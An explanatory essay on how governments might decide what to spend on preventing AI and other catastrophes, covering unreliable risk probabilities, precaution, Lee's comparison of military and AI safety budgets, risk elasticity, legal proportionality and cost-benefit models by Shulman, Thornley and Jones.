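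*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey that found more than half of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development. That doesn't imply a high probability of disaster. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 percent could favour a slowdown if they expect little benefit from moving fast, or if they mainly want time to deal with lost jobs. The Bloomberg article on insider.gr raises the question of whether AI will kill everyone and reasonably answers "nobody knows" and then "probably not".

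### Whether the numbers can guide a budget

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think estimates of existential risk from AI should not guide policy at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways of estimating a probability. Insurers can count past cases, but there are no comparable past cases for human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics and from the craters on other bodies, but there is no comparable theory of AI disasters. The third way is personal judgement, which in their view only puts a number on a feeling. AlgorithmWatch makes a similar complaint about false precision.

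A good record on other questions does not solve this. Suppose two forecasters predict 100 unrelated rare events. One gives each event a 0.1 percent chance and the other gives 1 percent. The chance that none of the events will happen is about 90 percent if the first forecaster is right and 37 percent if the second is. So if none happens, an observer has only weak evidence about which forecaster to trust, even though one of them was wrong by a factor of ten.

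The usual scoring rule, which squares the difference between the forecast and what happened, barely penalizes such errors either. If the true chance is 0.1 percent, a forecaster who says 1 percent adds an average of only 0.00008 to her penalty for each question. One who says 60 percent for a fair coin toss adds 0.01, more than 100 times as much. Superforecasters have earned their reputation mostly on questions more like the coin toss. Their forecasts about AI have sometimes been too cautious. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. The AI specialists gave 8.6 percent, which was closer but still low.

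Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a fairly worried AI specialist and a fairly relaxed superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100 in their estimates of the chance of extinction. They object on grounds of legitimacy too, arguing that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that "some experts feel that the chance is 10 percent" is not such a reason.

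Defenders reply that any budget, even zero, implies some estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose the world's governments could spend $1 billion a year on measures that would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and would pay up to $10 million to prevent one death. If the catastrophe would kill 100,000 people, the money is well spent only if the yearly chance is above 1 percent. If it would kill 830 million, a chance of about one in 830,000 is enough. Governments that refuse to spend the money are acting as if the chance were below the relevant threshold, or as if the measures would not work.

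This reply is correct, but it shows only that officials can't avoid making a judgement, not that anybody's figure is accurate. The sensible test is whether the decision would change within the range of serious estimates. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 2.1 percent is about 0.03 percent a year, more than 200 times the chance needed to justify the $1 billion. The AI specialists' figure is higher, so both groups could approve the budget without settling their disagreement.

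Suppose a much costlier policy, halting some AI development, cost $1 trillion a year and also cut the risk by a tenth. It would be worth its cost only if the yearly chance of such harm were at least about 0.12 percent. The AI specialists' figure, about 0.15 percent a year, is just above that, and the superforecasters' figure is well below it. The decision therefore depends entirely on a disagreement that nobody knows how to resolve, and Narayanan and Kapoor's warning fully applies. Both examples also assume that the measures would cut the risk by a tenth, and there is even less evidence for that than for the size of the risk. The spending models that use these probabilities have both problems.

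The reply could also justify spending on imaginary dangers. A person can invent a disaster that would kill everyone, give it a one in a million chance, and demand $1 billion to prevent it. A government therefore has to ask for some evidence that a danger is real before paying to prevent it. There is more evidence of AI risk now than there was before, including the breach of Hugging Face, but a survey of opinions can't provide that kind of evidence.

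### Deciding without a probability

In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner suggested dividing what a government spends each year on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is roughly the yearly chance of disaster that the spending implies, assuming the money removes the whole danger. A government that spends $1 billion a year to prevent a loss of $1 trillion is acting as if that chance were about 0.1 percent. If nobody who knows the subject thinks the chance is that low, the government is probably spending too little.

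Posner also proposed looking for a range of spending instead of a single best amount. At the bottom of the range, an extra dollar clearly does more good than it costs, and at the top it clearly does not. An official who stays within the range avoids the worst errors without knowing the exact probability of disaster. But the range may be so wide that it excludes almost no amount anyone has proposed.

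The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considered a different rule, called maximin, in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). Under this rule, one chooses the option whose worst possible result is least bad. A hiker who finds a mushroom she can't identify should leave it alone, because the worst result of eating it is death and the worst result of leaving it is going without it. She doesn't need to know what share of such mushrooms are poisonous. Sunstein thinks the rule makes sense when people can't assign probabilities, one result is far worse than the others, and avoiding it doesn't require giving up too much. If people do have some idea of the probabilities, maximin can be foolish, since it would also stop the hiker from ever crossing a road because she might be killed.

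In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed why the largest disasters can dominate a calculation of expected harm. His argument depends on how quickly disasters become less probable as they get bigger. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an event that kills about 1,000 people, and each event ten times as large is ten times less probable. Each size of event then adds ten expected deaths, for a total of 70 across the seven sizes from 1,000 to one billion deaths. If each event ten times as large is only five times less probable, the expected deaths double at each step, the total rises to 1,270, and the largest event accounts for about half of it.

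Nobody has enough data on very large disasters to tell these two cases apart. If losses can grow without limit, as Weitzman assumes, the expected loss can become infinite, and a society would give up almost everything to avoid the danger. Weitzman did not recommend that. He thought economists should be less confident in cost-benefit figures that leave out the extremes, and that governments should try to learn how probable the extremes are and prepare ways to respond if early signs appear. The economist William Nordhaus objected that the infinite result holds only under special conditions. That seems right, but a finite loss of eight billion lives is still enough to dominate most budgets. The same reasoning applies to engineered pandemics and nuclear war, so it gives no reason to put AI ahead of them.

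Precaution isn't a useful guide when the alternative is dangerous too. If the hiker is starving, she could die from eating the mushroom or from not eating it, so she can no longer use maximin to decide. Sunstein made this criticism of strict precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A rule against any action that could have a catastrophic result will often rule out doing nothing as well.

A halt to advanced AI is a case of this kind. The worst result of continuing is that AI kills everyone, while the worst result of stopping might be a pandemic that better AI would have helped scientists contain, or the same disaster caused a few years later by a less careful country that took the lead. People who favour a halt may think these last two results much less probable, and they may well be right, but that argument relies on probabilities. Precaution is a clearer guide to smaller measures, such as requiring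 companies to report dangerous incidents or checking who orders synthetic DNA. These measures could fail or be a nuisance, and they use money that could be spent on other things, but it is hard to see how they could kill millions of people.

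## Whether spending should match the size of the harm

People who agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is can still disagree about how much to spend on preventing it. Defenders of a large budget often argue that spending should be proportional to the harm without giving figures, as Hendrycks did in 2023. Lee gives figures in *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, published on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write. In it, Lee asks American policymakers to bring spending on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) into line with the military budget. Lee is the only listed signatory, but the letter includes steps in the argument that better-known statements leave out.

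### Eight thousand to one

The letter's argument has six steps:

1. The United States spends about $800 billion a year on its military and $0.1 billion on AI safety, which is 8,000 times less.
2. Raising either budget by 10 percent would lower the risk it addresses by a similar percentage. This premise appears only in a footnote.
3. A government that spends 8,000 times less on AI risk must therefore believe that the risk is 8,000 times smaller.
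4. The military risk to a country as powerful as the United States is no worse than an 8 percent chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. This is also in a footnote. Dividing 8 percent by 8,000 gives 0.001 percent for AI.
5. The median superforecaster gave a 2.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe of that size, and AI experts and the public gave higher figures.
6. The government must therefore either spend much more on AI safety or be 99.95 percent certain that most of these people are wrong.

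The figure of 99.95 percent follows from the laws of probability and does not depend on the military comparison. Suppose an official says the risk is 0.001 percent but admits a 1 in 1,000 chance that further study would persuade her it is 2 percent. That chance alone implies a risk of at least 0.002 percent, which contradicts her estimate. To keep to 0.001 percent, she has to put the chance of being persuaded below 1 in 2,000, which means being more than 99.95 percent sure that further study will not persuade her.

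The spending figures are weaker. In the notes, Lee gives $10 million as the budget of the US AI Safety Institute, and $0.1 billion to $0.2 billion as AI safety funding for the whole world. The letter therefore compares one country's military spending with the whole world's AI safety funding. Comparing only US government budgets would have given an 80,000-fold gap. The letter also leaves out the possibility that a pacifist could accept the first five steps and, just as consistently, call for a smaller military budget.

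### The budgets in 2026

The closest later equivalent to the letter's $800 billion is the $838.7 billion in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, which covers the Pentagon's regular budget for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent* (Liang and Flatoff, 2026) puts all national defence spending at $1.05 trillion, including nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy and extra money from a budget law passed in 2025.

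The administration requested $87 billion for nuclear forces for 2026, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book* (2026). The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimated that the United States spent $69.2 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, as reported in ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) gives a projected average of about $95 billion a year over the decade.

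The government spends far less on keeping such weapons out of other hands. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* describes a programme that removes weapons-usable uranium from other countries, helps catch smugglers, reviews about 10,000 export licence applications and keeps a team ready for nuclear emergencies. The Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction programme helps other countries secure or destroy dangerous weapons and materials, and the Office of Management and Budget (2026) released $283 million for it. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the health department, develops, buys and stores vaccines and drugs for biological threats. ASPR (2026) planned to spend $3.2 billion on this work in fiscal 2026, including $1 billion for the national stockpile.

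International bodies have smaller budgets. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects chemical ones. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, only a small support unit in Geneva. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *The Precipice* (2020) that the Convention's yearly budget of $1.4 million was less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

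The figures for AI are less complete. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on safety, and a total would be hard to interpret, because training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Companies' promises don't show what they actually spend either. In 2023 OpenAI promised that research on controlling superhuman AI would get a fifth of the computing power the company then had, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later.

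| Purpose | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| American national defence | $1,050 billion | Fiscal 2026 |
| Regular Pentagon budget | $838.7 billion | Fiscal 2026, part of the row above |
| American nuclear forces | $87 billion | Request for fiscal 2026, part of national defence |
| American medical preparedness, including biodefence | $3.2 billion | Fiscal 2026 |
| American nuclear non-proliferation | $2.4 billion | Fiscal 2026 |
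| Cooperative Threat Reduction | $0.28 billion | Fiscal 2026 |
| IAEA | Roughly $0.5 billion | Regular yearly budget in recent years |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Roughly $0.1 billion | Yearly budget in recent years |
| Biological Weapons Convention, with its support unit | $1.4 million | Ord's figure from 2020 |
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants | Over $1 billion | Projection for 2026 |
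| Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI grants | $29 million | 2025 |
| Britain's AI institute | £100 million | Initial funding in 2023, not a yearly sum |
| The American AI institute | $10 million | The letter's figure, from 2024 |
| AI companies' safety work | Rarely disclosed | – |

### Whether arsenals belong in the comparison

Coefficient Giving's projected spending for 2026 is ten times the letter's figure for all AI safety work. Using it instead reduces the ratio from 8,000 to about 840.

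The choice of comparison matters even more. The Pentagon pays soldiers, protects allies and fights wars, and much of that has little to do with preventing hundreds of millions of deaths. Nuclear forces are themselves weapons of mass destruction, so spending on them isn't a close comparison either. The programs most like AI safety work are non-proliferation, threat reduction and medical preparedness, which together cost the United States about $5.9 billion in 2026.

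| American spending | Ratio to Coefficient Giving's $1 billion | Ratio to the American AI institute's $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Regular Pentagon budget | 840 | 84,000 |
| Nuclear forces | 87 | 8,700 |
| Non-proliferation, threat reduction and medical preparedness | 6 | 590 |

An advocate can therefore report a gap of 6-fold or 84,000-fold using real figures. The bottom row is the fairest comparison for an argument about protection from mass killing. Even in that row, the government spends far more on older dangers than it spent on its AI institute.

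Officials would object to leaving the arsenal out. The Department of Energy calls the nuclear stockpile a critical part of deterring strategic attacks. Lopez (2026), in *War Department's $1.5 Trillion Budget Proposal Includes Sizable Nuclear Triad Investment*, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling senators that "if you get that wrong, you get everything else wrong". If nuclear weapons prevent nuclear war, some of the $87 billion belongs in the comparison. But the weapons also make an accidental nuclear war possible, so some of the money may increase the danger. Including even a small share would change the result. The Congressional Budget Office allowed $129 billion over ten years just for cost overruns in nuclear programmes, which is about $13 billion a year, more than twice the total in the bottom row.

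The bottom row also includes work on natural diseases. In its plan for 2025 to 2029, ASPR (2026) estimates that about 65 percent of the money needed would go to emerging infections and to measures that work against many threats. More would go to pandemic influenza than to any other single threat. A little of the non-proliferation money already goes to AI risk, since the Department of Energy wants experts who can judge what information the most advanced models can provide about nuclear and radiological weapons.

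Recent budget requests are another reason to be cautious about using existing spending as a standard. For 2027, the administration asked for about $3.3 billion more for the Department of Energy's weapons work but only $23 million more for non-proliferation. According to *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* (Liang, 2026), it also proposed cutting Cooperative Threat Reduction by 22 percent, mostly from work on biological threats. ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* was $355 million below the agency's 2026 budget. These choices may reflect careful judgement of the dangers, but they may equally reflect habit and lobbying. If the military budget is too large, an AI budget that matched it would be too large as well.

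### How to divide a fixed budget

Suppose a government has a fixed sum to spend on two threats and wants to minimize the total expected loss. For each threat, let *s* be the spending on it, *p* the probability that it strikes despite that spending, and *L* the loss if it does. The expected loss from each threat is then *p* × *L*.

If the next $1 million would prevent ten expected deaths from floods but only four from wildfires, the government can save six lives by moving $1 million from wildfires to floods. It should keep moving money until the last $1 million does equal good in both places. Writing *m* for the marginal risk reduction, here the fall in probability from one more dollar, the best division satisfies:

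m₁ × L₁ = m₂ × L₂

The elasticity of risk, *e*, is the percentage by which *p* falls when *s* rises by 1 percent. One percent of the spending is *s*/100 dollars, and it lowers the probability by *e* × *p*/100. Dividing the fall by the cost gives *m* = *e* × *p*/*s*. Putting this into the equation above and rearranging gives:

s₁ / s₂ = (e₁ × p₁ × L₁) / (e₂ × p₂ × L₂)

Spending on each threat should therefore be proportional to its elasticity multiplied by its remaining expected harm.

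For example, suppose the government spends $90 million on floods, which still kill 300 people in an average year, and $10 million on wildfires, which kill 100. The elasticity is 0.3 for floods and 0.1 for wildfires. Another 1 percent for floods costs $900,000 and prevents 0.9 deaths. Another 1 percent for wildfires costs $100,000 and prevents 0.1 deaths. Either way, preventing one more death costs $1 million, so moving money between them would not prevent more deaths. Floods get nine times as much even though they do only three times as much harm, because flood spending is also three times as effective in percentage terms.

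The rule assumes that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. If a defence is useless until it is complete, dividing money so that the last dollar spent on each problem achieves the same amount could be the worst choice. Elasticity and remaining harm also change as spending changes, so the rule is more useful for checking a proposed division than for producing one from today's figures.

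A low risk of invasion is not by itself evidence that a military budget is out of date. Suppose a dyke has reduced the yearly chance of a flood from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, and a 1 percent cut in its upkeep would double the remaining chance. The remaining harm is small, but the elasticity is about 100, so the dyke's budget is justified. A large budget for an army that keeps invaders away could be justified for the same reason, even if little danger remains.

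The rule divides a budget but does not determine how large the budget should be. That depends on how much people would give up to be safer. The economist Charles Jones used this approach to arrive at 1 to 15 percent of income, according to the summary in *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety*.

### When matching the harm gives the wrong answer

If the elasticities are equal, they cancel, and spending should be proportional to remaining harm. The letter uses this rule, and its footnote about equal effectiveness states the condition the rule requires. If AI and military threats leave equal remaining harm, spending 8,000 times as much on military threats is right only if the elasticity for AI risk is 8,000 times smaller.

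Matching spending to harm fails badly when some problems respond to spending much less than others. Imagine a town with $1 million to spend on two diseases. One kills 99 people a year, and no amount of money would save any of them. The other kills one person a year, and $100,000 of vaccine would end it. If the town matched its spending to the harm, it would waste $990,000 on the deadlier disease and have only enough left for a tenth of the vaccine. It should buy all the vaccine and look for other uses for the remaining $900,000.

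One of the letter's readers called its opening inference a non sequitur because the right ratio of spending need not match the ratio of the risks. Lee answered that a difference this large still needs an explanation. If a chief executive hires Alice instead of Bob, people reasonably infer that she thinks Alice is better for the company, unless she can give another reason. This is fair, and the allocation rule shows what the explanation would have to be. Another reader mentioned political motives, but these do not supply that explanation. Congress may fund military contracts because they bring jobs to voters, but that does not show that the contracts prevent more harm.

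The letter's second answer is that doubt about whether money works should not reduce a budget by very much. If money has a 50 percent chance of working as well against AI risk as against military risk, and a 50 percent chance of doing nothing, the expected elasticity is half as large, and so is the right budget. To justify an 8,000-fold difference through doubt alone, an official would have to be about 99.99 percent sure that the money would achieve nothing, and few people could defend that much confidence about such a new problem.

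This argument is strong against a factor of 8,000 but weak against a factor of 100. It covers only two possibilities, and it is more likely that money helps, but much less than it helps an army. The table shows the AI spending that would be implied by the letter's 8 percent for military risk, the superforecasters' 2.1 percent for AI and the regular Pentagon budget.

| Elasticity of AI risk compared with military risk | Implied yearly spending on AI risk |
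|---|---|
| Equal | $220 billion |
| One tenth | $22 billion |
| One hundredth | $2.2 billion |
| One eight-thousandth | $28 million |

Coefficient Giving's $1 billion would be about right if AI risk responded 220 times less to spending than military risk does. All these sums depend on the guess that military risk is 8 percent, and would double if it were 4 percent. They also assume that the Pentagon's budget is the right size and that AI risk stays at 2.1 percent however much anyone spends. If the spending worked, the remaining risk would fall, and so would the amount worth spending.

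Equal elasticity is also hard to believe. In the footnote's example, 10 percent more spending reduces a risk by 10 percent. At the letter's figure of $0.1 billion, another $10 million would then remove a tenth of the danger from AI. If that relationship held as budgets grew, the tenfold increase to $1 billion would have reduced the risk to about a tenth of what it would otherwise have been. It would be surprising if any funder had achieved that. But nobody has measured the elasticity of AI risk, so the cases for $2 billion and $200 billion both depend on judgement.

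### Whether there is anything to buy

One reader of the letter objected that an army can spend more money by buying more of what it has and developing better versions, but nobody knows how to buy AI safety in the same way. The reader thought the elasticity in the allocation rule might therefore be close to zero.

Lee replied with a story about a country whose enemies are building swarms of drones that can cheaply destroy its tanks and aircraft carriers. Some of its experts propose lasers, but others answer that the enemy will attack in bad weather, when lasers cannot reach their targets. Every defence they test fails. Lee thinks the country should spend about as much as before while it explores every possibility, and certainly should not cut its military budget a hundredfold.

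The reader replied that "concrete plans translate into a budget" but determination does not. Pressed for a plan, Lee suggested paying AI companies to protect their networks from hackers and to adopt promising but expensive safety methods, giving grants to universities, and teaching people about the risk. Lee also proposed a reserve fund. If governments ever had to shut down advanced AI quickly, they could use the fund to compensate workers and buy out businesses that depended on AI.

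Real armies spend money on defences that may not work. Liang and Flatoff report that Congress provided $1.7 billion in 2026 for satellites that warn of missiles and track them, even though the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, had found that the project had not yet demonstrated accurate tracking. But an army usually spends far less on designing a weapon than on buying it in quantity. The 2027 request that Liang describes includes $92 million for an early-stage nuclear bunker-buster and $16.1 billion for a new class of submarine as production expands. A sensible country facing the drones would probably pay for many prototypes and keep most of its money until one worked. It might also try to negotiate a ban or destroy the drone factories, neither of which depends much on the research budget.

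The drone story therefore supports a varied research programme and a reserve, but it gives little reason to spend as much on AI safety as on an army. The time it takes to train experienced researchers also limits how much money can be put to use quickly. Lee argues that if pausing AI development to gain time would help, more money for research should help too. Sometimes it would, but more money cannot shorten a study of how a model behaves over two years.

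The objection is much weaker for harm that people cause with AI's help. A government does not need to understand how a language model works to store vaccines or protect a hospital's computers. ASPR says that money for the national stockpile has not kept pace with the cost of everything it is supposed to hold, so there are already things to buy. Whether there is enough to buy depends on the budget. Coefficient Giving apparently expects to find more than $1 billion worth of AI safety work in 2026, but that is no evidence that anyone could spend $220 billion well.

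### Whether safety money speeds up AI

Another reader thought more spending on safety would mainly accelerate AI development. If so, the elasticity could be negative, meaning a larger budget would make a catastrophe more likely.

Lee answers by treating the problem as a race between research on alignment and research on making AI more capable. The letter puts yearly spending at $0.1 billion to $0.2 billion on alignment and $200 billion to more than $600 billion on capabilities. If the letter caused both to rise by $1 billion, alignment funding would be at least six times as large, while capabilities funding would grow by at most half a percent. Lee expects that the race would continue elsewhere even if the United States, China and the European Union all stopped advanced development, so the same reasoning would apply.

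The numbers have since changed, but the argument still holds. If safety spending starts at $1 billion, adding another $1 billion would only double it. If the world spends $400 billion on capabilities, the middle of the letter's range, capabilities would also have to double to keep the ratio the same. Each added dollar of safety research would therefore have to advance AI as much as $400 spent on advancing it directly.

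Most safety work surely does not do that, but a single idea can be worth far more than it cost, and comparing budgets would not show this. Researchers worried about safety helped develop a method in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. Companies then used it to turn language models into products such as ChatGPT, which attracted enormous investment.

The danger also depends on what the money buys. Protecting a company's models from theft adds little to what they can do, whereas research that makes them more reliable may also make them more profitable. A government that takes AI more seriously might decide to build it faster, before a rival does. Lee points out that a worldwide halt would require governments to become alarmed, but a government can be alarmed about a rival's AI and still see little danger in its own.

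### The legal meaning of "proportionate"

Lawyers use "proportionate" differently. In European Union law and in many countries' constitutional law, a measure that restricts people's rights must serve a legitimate aim, be capable of achieving it, and burden people no more than the aim requires. Many courts also ask whether the burden is too great for the benefit.

A measure can pass the budget test and fail the legal one. Suppose a government orders AI companies to have staff read every customer's conversations to catch anyone planning a biological attack. This would cost the treasury almost nothing and might prevent some attacks, so it would look like excellent value. A court could still strike it down if reading only the conversations flagged by a filter would work nearly as well. Conversely, a $20 billion stockpile of a useless vaccine would be far out of proportion to the harm it prevented,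 but a court would probably have no reason to stop it because it would restrict nobody's rights.

Proportionality in budgeting can require a government to do more, while in law it mostly limits what the government may do to people. A very large expected harm can justify a very large research budget, but it doesn't show that a ban is lawful, because a court may ask whether testing models before their release would have been enough.

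## What cost-benefit analysis says about how much to spend

The allocation rule doesn't determine how large the total budget should be. Economists estimate that by comparing what people would pay to be a little safer with what the safety costs, a method governments already use for road barriers and air pollution. For AI, this method can justify spending far more than the US government does now, even if the money reduces the risk only slightly. It gives much weaker support to the claim that a country should spend several percent of its income, because the best-known calculation behind that claim appears to contain a mistake.

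### The value of a statistical life

Suppose a crash barrier would lower the yearly chance of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of 10,000 drivers, and each driver would pay up to $1,000 a year for it. Together they would pay up to $10 million a year, and the barrier would prevent one death a year on average. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is then $10 million. This figure describes only how people trade money for small changes in risk, not the price of any particular person's life. Hardly anyone would agree to die for $10 million, and most parents would pay everything they have to save a child.

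Economists find out what people would pay by asking them or by watching what they do, such as how much they spend on bicycle helmets or how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Two other American agencies used about $12 million. Chevalier (2025) reports in *Existential AI risk* that estimates for Europe are about half as large, in line with lower incomes there.

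The benefit of a safety programme is the fall in the probability of a disaster, multiplied by the number of deaths and by the value of a statistical life (VSL). This benefit can be large even if the disaster would not cause extinction. Suppose an AI-assisted attack would kill one million Americans, slightly fewer than Covid-19 did. At a VSL of $10 million, the loss would be $10 trillion. A programme that cut the yearly probability of the attack from 0.3 to 0.2 percent would prevent an expected 1,000 deaths a year. That is worth $10 billion a year, nearly twice the $5.9 billion that the United States spent in 2026 on non-proliferation, threat reduction and medical preparedness combined.

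The programme's value depends heavily on how much it lowers the probability. A cut of 0.01 percentage points would be worth $1 billion a year. If the probability started at 0.05 percent, no programme could cut it by 0.1 percentage points, and removing the danger would be worth $5 billion a year.

Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have come about once a century, which suggests a yearly chance of about 1 percent. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so reducing the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. There is no such historical record for AI, so its starting probability and the size of any reduction are both judgements.

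### A package against three catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley apply the method to events that would kill at least five billion people. They use Toby Ord's probabilities for the next hundred years: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If the risk stays constant, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is about 1.85 percent per decade. An average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

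They propose a package of measures for the US government and add up its cost over a decade.

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| The Biden administration's plans against biological threats, extended from five years to ten | $176.4 billion |
| A network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
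| Measures against nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | Up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

To be cautious, they assume a cost of $400 billion. They then estimate the benefit in five steps:

1. The package cuts the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 pp.
2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion of about nine billion people, so each American's chance of dying falls by about 0.055 pp.
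3. Among 330 million Americans, this prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
4. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. The government pays at once, but the benefit may come only at the end of the decade. Discounting it by 7 percent a year, the highest rate that American agencies use, leaves $646 billion.

The package's benefit therefore exceeds its cost by $246 billion. The benefit rises to about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost, with the main VSL of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3 percent and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points. Most of that increase comes from the larger risk reduction.

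The case for the spending is weaker if we value years of healthy life, as health economists often do, instead of whole lives. At $100,000 a year, Shulman and Thornley get a benefit of $412 billion, only just above the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers often cite, the benefit would be half that, less than the cost unless the package cut the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure dates from the mid-1990s and never had much justification, which seems fair.

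The 0.1 pp figure is their judgement about the whole package. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That would remove about a twentieth of the risk, which is a modest effect to claim for $400 billion. But the calculation takes this figure as given, and the package would fail the cost-benefit test if the true reduction were below about 0.06 pp.

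### The share for AI

AI gets at most $10 billion of the package, about 3 percent of the itemised cost, while measures against biological threats get more than 90 percent. The total is therefore weak evidence about how much to spend on AI. If the AI spending achieved nothing and the other measures cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the package would still pass the cost-benefit test, even though up to $10 billion would be wasted.

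The AI share can be tested separately on the same assumptions. Since a cut of 0.1 pp is worth $646 billion, spending $10 billion pays for itself if it cuts the risk by just under 0.0016 pp, or about 1 chance in 65,000. On Ord's figures, the risk from AI is about 1 percent per decade, so the spending would break even by removing less than a five-hundredth of it. The superforecasters' median for extinction by AI was far lower, at 0.38 percent by 2100. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 0.05 percent per decade, and the spending would have to remove about 3 percent of it to break even.

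Those thresholds are low enough that it is hard to argue a rich country should spend almost nothing. But nobody could observe whether a programme had met them, because a fall of 1 in 65,000 in the chance of an unprecedented event would not show up in any statistics. Officials would have to judge the programme by intermediate results, such as whether evaluators find dangerous behaviour before a model is released.

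Shulman and Thornley also assumed that the world was spending less than $100 million a year on catastrophic AI risk. Coefficient Giving alone now expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. At that rate, it would commit more than $10 billion in a decade. If private donors have already paid for the best projects, another $10 billion would probably reduce the risk by less than the first $10 billion.

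### Jones's model

In Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a Stanford economist reaches much larger sums. He imagines a typical American who divides income between consumption, *c*, and safety, *x*. After some years, humanity either survives or becomes extinct. The chance of extinction, δ(*x*), falls as people spend more on safety. If people survive, the rest of their lives is worth *V*, which a factor β discounts because it lies in the future. The best choice satisfies:

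u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the satisfaction a person loses by consuming one dollar less now. The right side is the reduction in extinction risk from spending that dollar on safety, multiplied by the value of the life it might save. People should keep moving money into safety until the two sides are equal.

Jones rearranges the condition to show what the best budget depends on. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety:

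s / (1 − s) = elasticity of risk × risk × value of life

He measures the value of life in years of consumption. An American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. He thinks that 1 percent more spending would plausibly reduce the risk by at least 0.01 percent, an elasticity of 0.01, and he assumes the risk is 1 percent. Multiplying the elasticity, the risk and the value of life gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

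A single elasticity can't hold at every level of spending, so the full model uses a curve. In the baseline, spending could remove at most half of the 1 percent risk. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part, lowering the total risk to 0.75 percent. Spending another year's GDP would eliminate half of the remaining removable part, lowering the total to 0.625 percent. Jones finds that if the danger is ten years away, the best budget is 15.8 percent of GDP every year.

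The table shows how this changes when he alters one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Share of GDP each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Spending can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
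| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Five years until the danger instead of ten | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Twenty years until the danger | 10.2% | 0.62% |

More effective spending doesn't always justify a bigger budget. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80 percent of the removable risk, the best share of GDP to spend falls to 12.5 percent, because the spending removes most of that risk sooner.

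Jones also ran ten million simulations, drawing each assumption at random from a range, such as 0 to 2 percent for the risk. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of them and zero in 33.1 percent, so fewer than 2 percent of runs produced a budget between those levels. The average depends on the ranges he chose, and it rose to 20.7 percent of GDP when he let the risk go as high as 10 percent.

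### When the best budget is zero

In Jones's model, the best budget is roughly zero when:

ξ × T × WTP < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years until the danger, and WTP is what people would pay, in years of GDP, to remove all the removable risk. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, people would pay a tenth as much, so the product falls to 0.3 and the best budget is zero.

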